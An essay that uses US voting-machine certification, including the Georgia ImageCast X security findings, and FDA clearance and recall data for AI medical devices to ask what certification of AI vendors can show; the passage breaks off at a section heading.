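# What certification of voting machines, medical software and forensic tools shows about certifying AI vendors

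## What a certificate claims, and how to tell whether it is true

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, process or organization meets a stated standard. Airlines, hospitals and election offices all depend on software that someone else has certified or approved, mostly because they have no practical way to check it themselves. Certification also has an economic purpose, because a certificate that works lets buyers see quality before they buy. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) notes that when buyers cannot do this, sellers gain little by offering higher quality, and quality across the market can fall.

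Buyers, investors and insurers want certificates for AI vendors because the details that distinguish a careful developer from a careless one are often confidential and take an expert to interpret, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues. Governments want them because most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists to inspect the most capable models. By August 2026, US state and federal lawmakers were proposing outside auditors to help, according to *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026).

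### The parties

For example, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, certifies American voting machines. According to its *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025), the Commission adopts the standard, a set of guidelines whose current version has more than 1,000 requirements. A test laboratory tests the manufacturer's machine and writes a report with a recommendation. The Commission reviews the report and decides whether to certify. Because this decision relies on the laboratory's work, the laboratory needs accreditation, a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to test or certify. A program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assesses the voting laboratories and recommends them to the Commission, which accredits them. The users of the certificates are the states, 41 of which require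 some part of this federal process.

So one agency sets the standard, does the accrediting and issues the certificate. Other schemes divide the work differently, but in most of them the maker pays for the testing, and often picks the tester. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) covers a scheme that the US and Canadian governments run for cryptographic modules, the components that handle a product's encryption. The vendor submits its module to an accredited laboratory "of its choice". If the laboratory finds a fault, it may work with the vendor to fix the fault before the government reviewers see the file. The certificate covers specific versions, so the user must check that the version on offer is one that passed.

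*ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), separates testing, which produces evidence, from attestation, which is a statement based on that evidence that a product meets the requirements. Attestation counts as certification only when an independent body makes the statement, so a test report alone is not a certificate. When the maker makes the statement, it is a supplier's declaration, which the primer recommends when the risk is low, the penalties are adequate or bad products can be effectively removed from the market. Terms are used more loosely in AI. *Assessing AI* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025) warns that people use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and that the words may lose their meaning. A developer that invites outsiders to spend a week trying to break its model has commissioned adversarial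 testing, meaning open-ended attempts to make a system fail. Such testing may be more useful than a certificate, but it isn't certification unless somebody independent states that the model meets a standard.

### Products, processes and companies

A product certificate is the easiest kind to understand. The certifier has evidence about a particular coffee pot or version of a program, and vouches for it. For mass-produced goods, the certifier can keep taking samples from shops to check that later units still match, which is called surveillance. Sampling copies of software is pointless because they are identical, but the maker keeps changing the program. The certifier therefore gives a fairly strong assurance about a version that may not be on sale for long.

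A process certificate covers how the maker built the product, including which reviews it held, what it documented and how it tested. Process certificates are attractive because no amount of testing covers everything a large program can do. The National Research Council committee accepted that point. It wrote that rigorous process is essential for keeping the evidence in order but "is not per se evidence of dependability", and it described claims of extraordinary dependability made on that basis as "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

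Vendor certification is one step further from the product, because it covers a company or its management practices, as with the ISO 9001 standard for quality management or ISO 27001 for information security. Within a scope stated in advance, an auditor compares the company's written policies and procedures with the standard and checks that the company follows them. The certificate can remain valid through many software releases and is relevant to products that do not exist yet, but it does not guarantee that any particular product works.

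Certificates for organizations are worth having too. The same committee thought the excellent record of aircraft software probably owed a great deal to the industry's safety culture, which is a property of organizations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI companies as a whole, partly because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, for instance if someone steals it or the company uses it internally without adequate controls.

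### Conformity and safety

All of these certificates are about conformity to a standard, which does not guarantee safety in use. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot show that the pot is electrically safe, however honestly the laboratory applies it.

The National Research Council report has a much grimmer one. A US soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS receiver, noticed a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". By design, the receiver reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change. Three soldiers reportedly died. The receiver had done what its designers intended, so a tester comparing it with its specification could have passed it in good conscience. The committee thought this pattern typical. Only a tiny proportion of software failures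 come from bugs in the strict sense, where the code departs from its specification; far more come from mistakes about what the software ought to do in the first place. (Security holes are a partial exception, since most of them do sit in the code.)

FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, does not purport to guarantee that a conforming module is secure, as Wikipedia's *FIPS 140* notes, let alone a larger system built around one. Users tend to assume that certification promises more. Financial auditors call the same problem the "expectations gap". The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors undertake to do much less.

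### What a pass is worth to a buyer

Even a certificate for exactly the right property may tell a buyer very little, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose 1,000 vendors sell some kind of software and 900 of them are sound, in whatever sense the buyer cares about. A certifier examines them all. It passes 95% of the sound vendors, which is 855, and 60% of the unsound ones, which is 60. The chance that a certified vendor is sound is then

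855 / (855 + 60) = 855 / 915 ≈ 93.4%.

The buyer was entitled to 90% confidence before looking at any certificate. Now replace the certifier with one that passes only 10% of unsound vendors and leave everything else alone:

855 / (855 + 10) = 855 / 865 ≈ 98.8%.

| | Certifier passes 60% of unsound vendors | Certifier passes 10% of unsound vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound vendors certified | 855 | 855 |
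| Unsound vendors certified | 60 | 10 |
| Share of all vendors certified | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| Certified vendors that are sound | 93.4% | 98.8% |
| Refused vendors that are sound | 52.9% | 33.3% |

Working in odds gives the same result. The buyer starts at 9 to 1 in favor of soundness, and a pass multiplies those odds by the pass rate for sound vendors divided by the pass rate for unsound ones. The multiplier is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, for the lax certifier and 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, for the strict one. Nearly all the value of the certificate comes from a low pass rate for unsound vendors. If the lax certifier passed every sound vendor, the buyer's confidence would rise only from 93.4% to 93.75%.

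The lax certificate cuts the buyer's chance of choosing an unsound vendor by about a third, from 10% to 6.6%, while the strict one cuts it to 1.2%. A refusal from the lax certifier is quite informative, since it lowers the chance that a vendor is sound from 90% to roughly even, but refused vendors rarely advertise the fact. The two certifiers pass similar shares of applicants, 91.5% for the lax one and 86.5% for the strict one, and nobody could tell from those figures alone which one to trust.

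The probability that a certified vendor is sound also depends on what share of vendors were sound to begin with. If only half were, the lax certificate would raise that probability from 50% to 61%, and the strict one would raise it to about 90%. In a young industry, nobody really knows the initial share.

The example treats certification only as a way to sort sound products from unsound ones, and leaves out repair. When a laboratory finds a fault and the vendor fixes it, an unsound product becomes sound, so a scheme that never refused anybody could still do some good.

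### Evidence that a scheme works

The most important number is therefore the share of unsound products that get certified. Nobody can look it up, because a diligent certifier would have refused any product it knew was unsound. In 2007 the National Research Council committee found that evidence for the efficacy of software certification was "hard to come by". The available evidence comes in four forms, all indirect and skewed.

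The defects that testers find and the maker fixes before approval are the most natural evidence to look at, but this work is mostly hidden from the public. In the cryptographic scheme, a laboratory risks penalties if it submits a module that does not conform, so it has a strong incentive to settle problems with the vendor first, and the public list shows only the modules that passed. Where defect counts exist, they are hard to interpret. Two hundred defects might mean a diligent laboratory, careless makers, or many trivial paperwork errors, and the maker might have caught some of them without the testing.

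Escaped defects are faults that were already in the product at certification but were discovered only afterwards. They are the strongest evidence against a scheme, but how many are found depends on who is looking. A popular product that outside researchers can take apart will accumulate a long list, while a worse product may have a clean record because its maker keeps researchers out. It also matters when a fault was introduced. In an FDA study of medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, almost 80% of the software recalls were traced to defects introduced during maintenance, so the original reviewers may have had nothing to find.

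Failures in use are closer to what people care about, but recalls and incident reports count only the failures that someone noticed, blamed on the product and reported. The National Research Council report cites a 1986 study in which the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office looked at more than 1,000 medical device failures. Some 37% of them could have caused death or serious injury, and only 1% had been reported to the FDA. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the page that introduces its public collection of incident reports, warns against using them to work out failure rates or compare devices, because reporting is incomplete, often nobody has verified the cause, and the reports don't show how often people use the device. A jump in reports could mean worse devices, more devices, or a hospital that has started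 filling in the forms. Some failures hardly ever produce a report, such as a program overstating a DNA match, which a jury has no way to notice.

The remaining test, which ought to be the best, is to compare certified products with uncertified ones. In the committee's example, Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, at the highest level that commercial products usually seek. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for roughly three years after the product's release. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, went on sale without an evaluation but with extra work during development, such as modeling likely attacks and scanning the code automatically for errors. It had critical vulnerabilities at about half the rate of Windows 2000. The committee concluded that there was no evidence that evaluated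 products had fewer vulnerabilities than others.

The conclusion seems fair, but the comparison is loose. Server 2003 was a later product from a company that had changed how it wrote code, and one of the committee's members had taken part in the work at Microsoft. The comparison shows that something other than certification made a large difference, but not how Windows 2000 would have fared without the evaluation. Elsewhere, comparisons may make certification look more effective than it is, because careful firms may be the ones that volunteer for it, and their products would have done well regardless. Where the law makes certification compulsory, there may be no uncertified products to compare.

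### Why defects get through

When a defect does escape, it matters a good deal why, because the cures have little in common.

Sometimes the standard did not cover the problem. The National Research Council committee compared the Common Criteria's focus on security features to judging a building's security by inspecting its door locks, when burglars look for an unguarded entrance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites an example that already exists in AI, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Better testers would not have helped, because the gap was in the requirements, which somebody has to rewrite.

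A certified product can also have a defect that the standard covered but the tester missed. Common Criteria evaluators at the usual commercial levels work largely from documents, and the committee thought a product could pass without the evaluators deeply understanding how it works. In aviation, one evaluator might be content to work through a checklist while another, drawing on experience, recorded many deficiencies, and the software standard gave no way to decide between them. Training, accreditation and adversarial testing are meant to address this problem.

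The remaining possibility is that the certifier had a motive not to find the problem. Makers who pay for certification can take their business elsewhere, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. A certifier or regulator is "captured" when it serves those it judges instead of those who rely on its judgement. Fixing this requires changing who picks the certifier, who pays it, or what it loses by being wrong, because more training does not remove the motive.

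These failures can be hard to tell apart in a real case, but a rough first step is to give the same product and standard to a second tester who is competent and has nothing to gain. If the second tester also misses the defect, the standard is at fault. The maker may be at fault too, since under the Common Criteria it can often leave troublesome features out of the configuration being evaluated. If the second tester finds the defect, the first either lacked the skill to find it or had a motive to pass the product, and a single case will seldom show which. A series of cases might, because honest incompetence should produce errors in both directions, including refusals of sound products, and should affect small and large clients alike. Errors that nearly always favor the applicant, and favor the biggest applicants most, are much harder to attribute to carelessness.

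## Voting machines in the United States

American voting machines are unusual among certified products because courts and state officials have more than once let outside experts take them apart. Anyone can therefore compare the reports of the laboratories the makers hired with what those experts found in machines that had passed testing.

### From application to polling place

A maker starts by registering with the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and choosing a laboratory. In October 2022 the country had only two accredited laboratories, according to the EAC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's Testing and Certification Program* (2023). The maker and the laboratory agree on the fees, the system and the version of the guidelines before they sign a contract. Some makers told the Inspector General's auditors that they chose by cost, availability,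 an existing relationship, or because a laboratory already had their equipment on site. Experiments with other kinds of auditors give reason to worry about letting makers choose and pay their own laboratories. But the Commission can't simply pay the laboratories itself, because it says it has no legal authority to collect money from makers for testing.

The laboratory first checks that the maker has submitted a finished product, with its source code and documents. It then writes a test plan, which Commission staff compare with the guidelines and approve in about two weeks. During testing, the laboratory, the maker and the Commission generally hold a weekly call. When something fails, the laboratory tells the maker and the Commission, the maker changes the machine if necessary, and the laboratory tests it again. Once Commission staff have reviewed the laboratory's report, the executive director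 decides whether to certify the machine. The process takes from six months to over a year, or one to four months for a minor modification.

Each state then decides what to require. By the Commission's count, only 12 states required full federal certification, 16 required systems to meet the basic rules that Congress wrote into law, such as letting voters check and correct a ballot before casting it, and the rest had requirements between these two levels. (Some states belonged to more than one group.) States may also want features that the federal tests did not cover, and these need another round of testing, often by the same laboratory. Pro V&V's *Test Report Dominion Voting Systems Democracy Suite (D-Suite) System Version 5.17S* (2023) describes one such round, for a version of a Dominion system with ranked-choice voting and modems for sending in results. The modem tests took place at Dominion's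 facility, and the laboratory watched by teleconference.

The inspector general's staff called the federal certification process "robust", but they had set out to describe it and did not try to measure whether it caught defects. They also found that the program was small, with a director and four specialists in February 2023, and had never formally assessed its own risks. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has few ways to check that a machine in use still matches the version it certified. When someone complained to the inspector general's hotline about EAC stickers on uncertified equipment, the EAC could contact the manufacturer or local officials, but it had no capacity to find out whether this was happening elsewhere.

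### What the laboratories report

*EAC VVSG 2.0 Certification Test Report* (2025), from the testing laboratory Pro V&V, describes the tests of Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1, a voting system that includes ballot scanners, a touchscreen for marking ballots and the software for running an election. The laboratory ran three mock general elections and two mock primaries on the system. It verified that the system could accurately read and count at least 10 million ballot positions, and it ran the equipment for 104 hours under varying environmental conditions. Automated tools scanned all the source code, and staff read a random 10% of it line by line.

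The results are much harder to determine from the public report. Pro V&V found no anomalies, which it defines as unexpected results that testers cannot explain or cannot reproduce. It logged each deficiency, meaning a departure from the guidelines, in a tracking system and labeled it significant or insignificant. Smartmatic had to identify the root cause of every significant deficiency and, according to the laboratory, fixed all deficiencies before testing ended. The public report omits how many deficiencies there were and how many were significant. Those details are in a proprietary attachment that was given to the Commission but not to voters.

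For twelve of the test areas, Pro V&V uses the same sentence: "Any noted discrepancies were successfully resolved by the conclusion of the test campaign." This doesn't give the number of discrepancies, and it would be true even if the testers had noted none. They probably did find some, since the laboratory mentions minor modifications to the system during testing, but the discrepancies could have been anything from a mislabeled menu to a way of losing votes. A table of counts by severity would hardly help an attacker and would help election officials somewhat, although a high count may mean that the code was bad or that the testers were thorough.

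Pro V&V also ruled a long list of requirements not applicable because the system lacked the relevant functions. It added many of them to the list, including those for straight-party voting and open primaries, after the Commission had approved the test plan. These exclusions are reasonable, but they mean that two systems certified to the same guidelines may have passed quite different tests.

The Election Assistance Commission's own review is better documented. The laboratory revised its report six times between late July and early September 2025, twice in response to the Commission's comments, and the Commission accepted the sixth revision in its *Approval of Smartmatic VSR1 2.1 Test Report* (2025). The staff therefore do read what they receive, but the revision history doesn't show whether they have ever overruled a laboratory on substance. The resulting *Certificate of Conformance Smartmatic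 VSR1 2.1* (2025) "applies only to the specific version and release of the product" in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated.

### Ciber

The Commission can also examine how a laboratory works, without waiting for defects to surface. It did so when it took over responsibility for testing from an association of state election directors. Under the association's scheme, the company Ciber had tested the software in most of the country's electronic voting systems. In 2006 the Commission's assessors found that Ciber was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it had done all the required tests. The Commission withheld Ciber's accreditation that summer without telling the public, which learned of it from *The New York Times* in January 2007.

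The Commission refused Ciber interim accreditation in 2007 but later accredited it under the permanent program. Ciber's records were so poor that nobody could tell whether it had done a test without recording it or had never done it. This does not prove that the machines Ciber had passed were bad, but they were already in use.

The checks on laboratories overlap a good deal. NIST's accreditation program assesses each laboratory every two years, and Commission staff also visit laboratories and assess them against some of the same standards. In 2021 the Commission stopped printing expiration dates on laboratories' certificates, and a laboratory now keeps its accreditation until the commissioners vote to revoke it. Two of the people the auditors interviewed disliked this change.

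### California looks again

In 2007, California Secretary of State Debra Bowen ordered a re-examination of many of the voting systems that the state had already certified. University of California computer scientists led this Top-to-Bottom Review, which took less than three months and covered systems from Diebold (later renamed Premier), Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. For each system, a team of six or seven people read the source code, a team of two or three studied the documents, and a "red team" attacked the system. The document reviewers could also see the reports from the laboratories that had tested the systems earlier. Separate reviewers tested whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

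The red teams got past the security of all three systems. Halderman (2023), a University of Michigan computer scientist who had worked on the source code review, recalled that the reviewers found ways to spread vote-stealing malware on the Diebold machines. On August 3, 2007, Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them on stricter conditions. She also rescinded approval of a fourth system, InkaVote Plus from Election Systems and Software, and restored it with conditions in January 2008, after a source code review and a red team test.

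The laboratories that did the earlier testing had the source code and the machines, as the reviewers did, but they were checking for conformity to a standard, while the reviewers were trying to break in. The reviewers' access is therefore a poor defense of the earlier testing, even if reviewers with such access will always find something. It is a fair reason to think their findings could overstate the danger to a particular election, since an attacker would not normally have the same access.

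The review is limited as evidence about today's scheme because these machines were certified under the older one, before the Commission's own program was properly running. The failures were those of the earlier scheme and California's own certifiers. Despite the review's findings, Georgia kept using the same Diebold models statewide, without patching them, until the end of 2019, and replaced them only after a federal judge ordered it to.

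### Georgia's ImageCast X

The replacement was Dominion's ImageCast X, an ordinary Android tablet with a printer and an app. The voter makes choices on the screen, and the machine prints a ballot that lists them in small type next to a QR code. A separate scanner counts the votes by reading only the QR code. Most places that have the machine provide it for voters who cannot easily mark paper by hand, but Georgia requires everyone who votes in person to use it.

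Voters and campaigners had been suing the state over its election technology since 2017, and in September 2020 the court let them test the new machine. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University did the testing in about 12 person-weeks. They acted as attackers and looked for any way in, rather than working through a checklist.

The most serious flaw they found was in how the ImageCast X loads an election. Before each election, county workers use a central computer to prepare compressed files describing the ballot, then carry them to every machine on USB sticks. The ImageCast X did not properly check where the unpacked files would go, so a doctored file could overwrite parts of the system and then run any program the attacker liked, with full control of the machine. An intruder who reached one computer in a county office could infect every touchscreen in the county without going near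 a polling place.

Other flaws took less skill to exploit. The researchers could forge the smart cards that identify technicians and poll workers, and could make voter cards that allowed an unlimited number of ballots. The machine came with a text editor and a terminal program, which together let anyone with access alter its logs using the on-screen keyboard. After a faulty update, a person could exit the voting app by plugging in a keyboard and pressing two keys. The machine's version of Android had received no updates, including security updates, since 2015.

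Malware on the machine could change the QR code and leave the text alone, and voters would be unable to notice. A hand count of the text would expose the change if the state did one. The malware could also change both, and then only voters could catch it, by reading their printouts. In a mock election that Halderman ran with his students, on machines rigged to change one vote per ballot, about 6% of participants reported the error.

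In June 2022 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed the findings, listed nine vulnerabilities, and advised officials to address them as soon as possible. No one has evidence that an attacker has used the vulnerabilities to change votes. Still, federally accredited laboratories had repeatedly tested this machine, and the Commission and several states had certified it.

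According to Halderman, the Commission replied that none of the vulnerabilities violated the certification requirements. This may well be true, since the system had passed under guidelines from 2005, three years before the first Android phone went on sale. If so, the requirements were at fault, and better testers applying them would also have passed the machine. This explanation is also convenient for a certifier, because it means that neither the laboratory nor the Commission overlooked anything.

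### MITRE's reply

Dominion's lawyers hired MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, to assess the study. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) treats the attacks as technically valid and examines whether anyone could use them to change a Georgia election. It judges all six attack scenarios "operationally infeasible". Five would affect one device at a time, and so too few votes to matter. The sixth could spread through the county's central computer, but MITRE's analysts thought the controls on access to Dominion's equipment and software would prevent it. They add that an audit comparing the text with the count could detect tampering with the QR codes.

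Halderman correctly objected that MITRE could not test anything because it never had the machine or its software, as MITRE itself acknowledges. This is perhaps not the strongest objection, since MITRE had granted that the attacks worked and was disputing whether attackers would have the opportunity to carry them out. It matters more that MITRE states, in a footnote on the first page of its summary, that its assessment "assumes strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. That assumption was false by the time MITRE published. Insiders in at least one Georgia county had given unauthorized people repeated access to the election equipment over several weeks in early 2021, and copies of the state's ImageCast X software had spread widely.

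The point about audits is also weak. When Halderman wrote the study, Georgia required a risk-limiting audit (a hand check of enough ballots to confirm the winner) for only one contest every two years. Auditing the printouts also doesn't help if the malware has changed the text along with the code. In June 2023, more than 25 security experts wrote to MITRE's chief executive asking MITRE to withdraw the report.

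The maker paid for MITRE's assessment, which reached a reassuring conclusion by assuming that the safeguards worked. MITRE was still asking a reasonable question, and a laboratory demonstration does not by itself show that anyone could steal an election.

### The patch that Georgia did not install

Dominion wrote new software, Democracy Suite 5.17, to deal with several of the flaws. The dates show where the time went.

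| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The researchers file their report with the court, under seal |
| December 2021 | The court directs the parties to share it with Dominion |
| October 2022 | Version 5.17 enters federal testing |
| March 16, 2023 | The Commission certifies version 5.17 |
| By June 2023 | Georgia announces that it will wait until after the 2024 presidential election |

Federal testing took about five of the forty months between the researchers' report and the November 2024 election, although makers of certified products often blame certification for slow security fixes. Court secrecy kept the findings from the manufacturer, Dominion, for another five months, and Dominion needed ten to get its new version into testing. The remaining twenty months of delay were Georgia's choice. The state promised "health checks" to confirm that the software had not changed, but Halderman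 pointed out that these would at best confirm that each machine was still running the vulnerable version.

Georgia could do this because the old version was still certified. Its certificate was stale, meaning that it no longer described the software in use or, as in this case, no longer covered the threats the software faced. Halderman wanted the Commission to decertify vulnerable versions once a fix was available, which would push states to install it. Decertifying a version a few weeks before an election could leave a county without a legal voting machine, but Georgia had more than a year and a half to install the fix.

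The Commission certified version 5.17 to the same 2005 guidelines. If the original flaws broke none of those requirements, testing against the requirements could not distinguish a repaired machine from an unrepaired one. The laboratory may have checked Dominion's fixes when it reviewed the changes, but the certificate alone gives no assurance that the fixes work. Halderman and Springall could not check because they did not have access to the new version.

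Computer scientist Andrew Appel writes in Princeton CITP's *Georgia still using tragicomically insecure voting system* that Georgia was still using the Dominion system in 2026 and had not applied the security patches. He was reporting on a newer analysis that Springall and two colleagues presented at a hacking conference in 2025. They found that every voting machine in a county uses the same secret key to check that its election files are genuine. Copies of the key are on the access cards that thousands of poll workers carry, and in files from five Georgia counties that somebody posted online.

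An attacker with the key would not need malware. Swapping two candidates in the election file would make the QR code count for the wrong one, while the printed text would still look right. A hand recount of the printed text could correct that. Changing a "vote for two" contest to "vote for one" would take away one of each voter's choices, and no recount could restore it. Appel recommended that Georgia let voters mark paper ballots by hand, which its existing scanners can count.

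### The 2021 guidelines

The Commission had meanwhile replaced its guidelines. The 2021 version requires makers to avoid unnecessary code, data paths and ports, which would seem to rule out leaving a terminal program on a voting machine. It also requires stronger checks on who is using the system, and it relies on a separate certification scheme for cryptographic modules to cover encryption. As written, it addresses much of what went wrong with the ImageCast X.

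Producing a machine certified under the 2021 guidelines took four years. The laboratories received accreditation to test against the guidelines only in late 2022, and some people in the industry told the inspector general's staff that no maker wanted to go first. SLI Compliance, the other accredited laboratory, then tested Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0 from May 2024 to April 2025 (Santos, 2025, *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System Test Report*). The Commission certified it on July 7, 2025, and Hart InterCivic (2025) announced it as the first system to pass under the guidelines. Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1 followed later that year. The Election Assistance Commission's *Approval of Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1 Test Report* (2026) accepted the laboratory's work on a successor to Hart's system in June 2026.

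Some outside evidence suggests that the newer machines are better. Appel, a demanding critic, thinks Hart's Vanguard is well ahead of Dominion in how it protects election files. But the new guidelines apply fully only to new systems, and a maker can keep modifying an old one. *Hart InterCivic Verity Voting 2.8 EAC Certification Test Report* (Santos, 2026) still gives the 2005 guidelines as the standard. Verity Voting 2.8 is a limited update to a system that the Commission had certified in March 2026, and the laboratory reviewed and tested it in two weeks.

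### Penetration testing by law

After the Georgia study, Halderman called for certification to include rigorous attempts to break into the machines, and two senators had introduced a bill to require them. Congress adopted the requirement in December 2025, in section 6805 of the annual defense authorization act. The Commission had 180 days to make penetration testing, a form of adversarial testing, a condition of certification. It also had to set up a program for accepting the results and vote on who may do the tests, based on their competence.

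The Election Assistance Commission responded that it already complied. Its *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026) is a memo to election officials dated June 15, about when the 180 days ran out. The memo explains that the Commission has required penetration testing of every system submitted since late 2022, under both the old and new guidelines. The voting laboratories' accreditation has covered the necessary skills since then. Dominion's patched version had entered testing in October 2022, so it may have just missed the requirement.

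The law allows a bigger change, because the Commission could choose any competent entity, including specialists who have never depended on voting-machine makers for business. Under the existing policy, the makers and the two laboratories manage the tests, along with the rest of the process.

Pro V&V's Smartmatic report lists penetration testing as one of the methods for checking system integrity, but has no section on it. The attacks appear under the security review, where testers tried to get past logins by guessing, insert commands into a database through a web form, and defeat physical seals and locks without being noticed. These are real attacks, but Pro V&V based its test cases on the guidelines and aimed them at the security measures Smartmatic had documented. The worst vulnerabilities in the ImageCast X were in places where no one had documented a security measure, because no one had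 thought one was needed.

Pro V&V does not state how many hours its testers spent on these attacks or whether any succeeded. It says only that Smartmatic resolved all the issues. The Commission's memo includes no results from more than three years of required penetration testing, such as how many systems the testers broke into.

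## Medical device software cleared by the FDA

The evidence on medical software is mostly statistical. Courts and state officials gave experts a handful of voting machines to take apart, whereas researchers studying medical devices have public lists of the products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market and of later recalls. By late 2024, the FDA had listed 950 of those products as using AI.

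### Substantial equivalence

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in class I, MRI scanners and infusion pumps in class II, and pacemakers in class III. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Nearly everything else the agency reviews, about 3,000 devices a year, takes a quicker route called the 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker tells the FDA 90 days in advance that it intends to sell a device and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.

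The new device and its predicate must have the same intended use. They must also work in the same way, or differ only in ways that raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. Where they differ, the FDA usually asks for performance data. For diagnostic software, these data can come from running the program on stored scans. The 510(k) does not require makers to test a device prospectively, on new patients. If the FDA finds that a device is not equivalent to its predicate, the maker can apply for premarket approval. If the device's risk is low or moderate, the maker can instead ask the FDA to classify it as a new type.

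This test lets small differences add up. Device B may be close enough to device A, and C to B, without C being much like A. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the ancestry of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from devices with no AI in them. The AI's task also often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology, where most AI devices are.

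### Clearance and certification

When the FDA clears a device through the 510(k) process, the maker may sell it. Clearance differs from certification because a certifier states that a product meets a standard, whereas the FDA decides whether the device is equivalent to another product, called the predicate. If the predicate was mediocre, an equivalent device may be mediocre too. The agency reserves the word "approved" for a stricter route. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* explains this distinction, but other researchers often ignore it. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) called their study *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, although most of its devices were cleared through the 510(k) process.

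Still, clearance has a lot in common with certification. A body other than the maker examines the maker's evidence, and doctors rely on the result. The decision covers the device as the maker described it, so a significant change may need a new clearance, unless the FDA has agreed to it in advance. Makers also help pay for the reviews. The Federal Register (2025) gives a figure of about $366 million in fees for fiscal 2026, before adjustments. But a maker that dislikes the FDA's decision can't pay another agency for clearance instead.

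### Recalls of AI devices

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product on the market that the FDA considers to violate the law. Companies nearly always do this voluntarily, though the agency can order a recall if a company refuses. For software, the correction may be only a patch.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against its recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. This total counts a recall once for each device it covered, so a single recall of five devices counts as five. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182, and lost or delayed functions caused 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. By the end of the study, 108 recalls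 were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Makers began 79 of the recalls, or 43.4%, within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Many AI devices are too recent to have had a late recall, which could inflate this share, but the early cluster still looks real in the researchers' estimates that allow for short follow-up. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years together, and 1.7% over the two years after that, so the yearly risk roughly halves after the first year and again after the third. Although 43.4% of recalls began within a year of clearance, more than 96% of devices got through that year without one.

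Lee and colleagues then looked in the FDA's public summaries for any clinical validation, whether a prospective trial or a test on existing data. Devices with none had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, a co-author, explained the missing trials to MedTech Dive, a trade publication: "it's not required, and so people don't do it". Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). The researchers suggest that investors may be pushing these companies to launch too fast, but say this needs more study.

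*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices from the same FDA list, up to the end of August 2024, and uses recall data from Windecker and colleagues. It counts 43 recalled devices, while Lee and colleagues count 60. Three extra months should not produce a gap that wide, so the two groups probably matched recalls to devices differently. Because most of the devices are the same in both studies, this one is not an independent check on Lee and colleagues' results.

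| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year, typical device (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

The raw recall rates in the table differ about threefold between devices with and without a study, which supports Lee and colleagues. The last column comes from a statistical model that also accounts for other features. In the model the difference shrinks to a percentage point or two, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Some of the shrinkage is deliberate, since the model pulls weak effects toward zero. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk of recall to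 more than triple the risk. Ren and colleagues nevertheless report an increased risk, because they had chosen a lenient threshold, an 80% probability that an effect pointed in a given direction.

Hardware made a much clearer difference. Makers recalled 29 of the 239 products that combined software with equipment (12.1%), but only 14 of the 664 standalone programs (2.1%). The hazard ratio for hardware in the model was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for hardware. The FDA's AI list includes scanners with an AI feature, so recalling one for a faulty motor counts as a recall of an AI device. Large public companies probably make most of the scanners, so hardware could explain a good part of the companies' bad recall record. Muehlematter and colleagues thought that only a few of the recalls they examined might have affected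 the AI components.

### Causes and predicates

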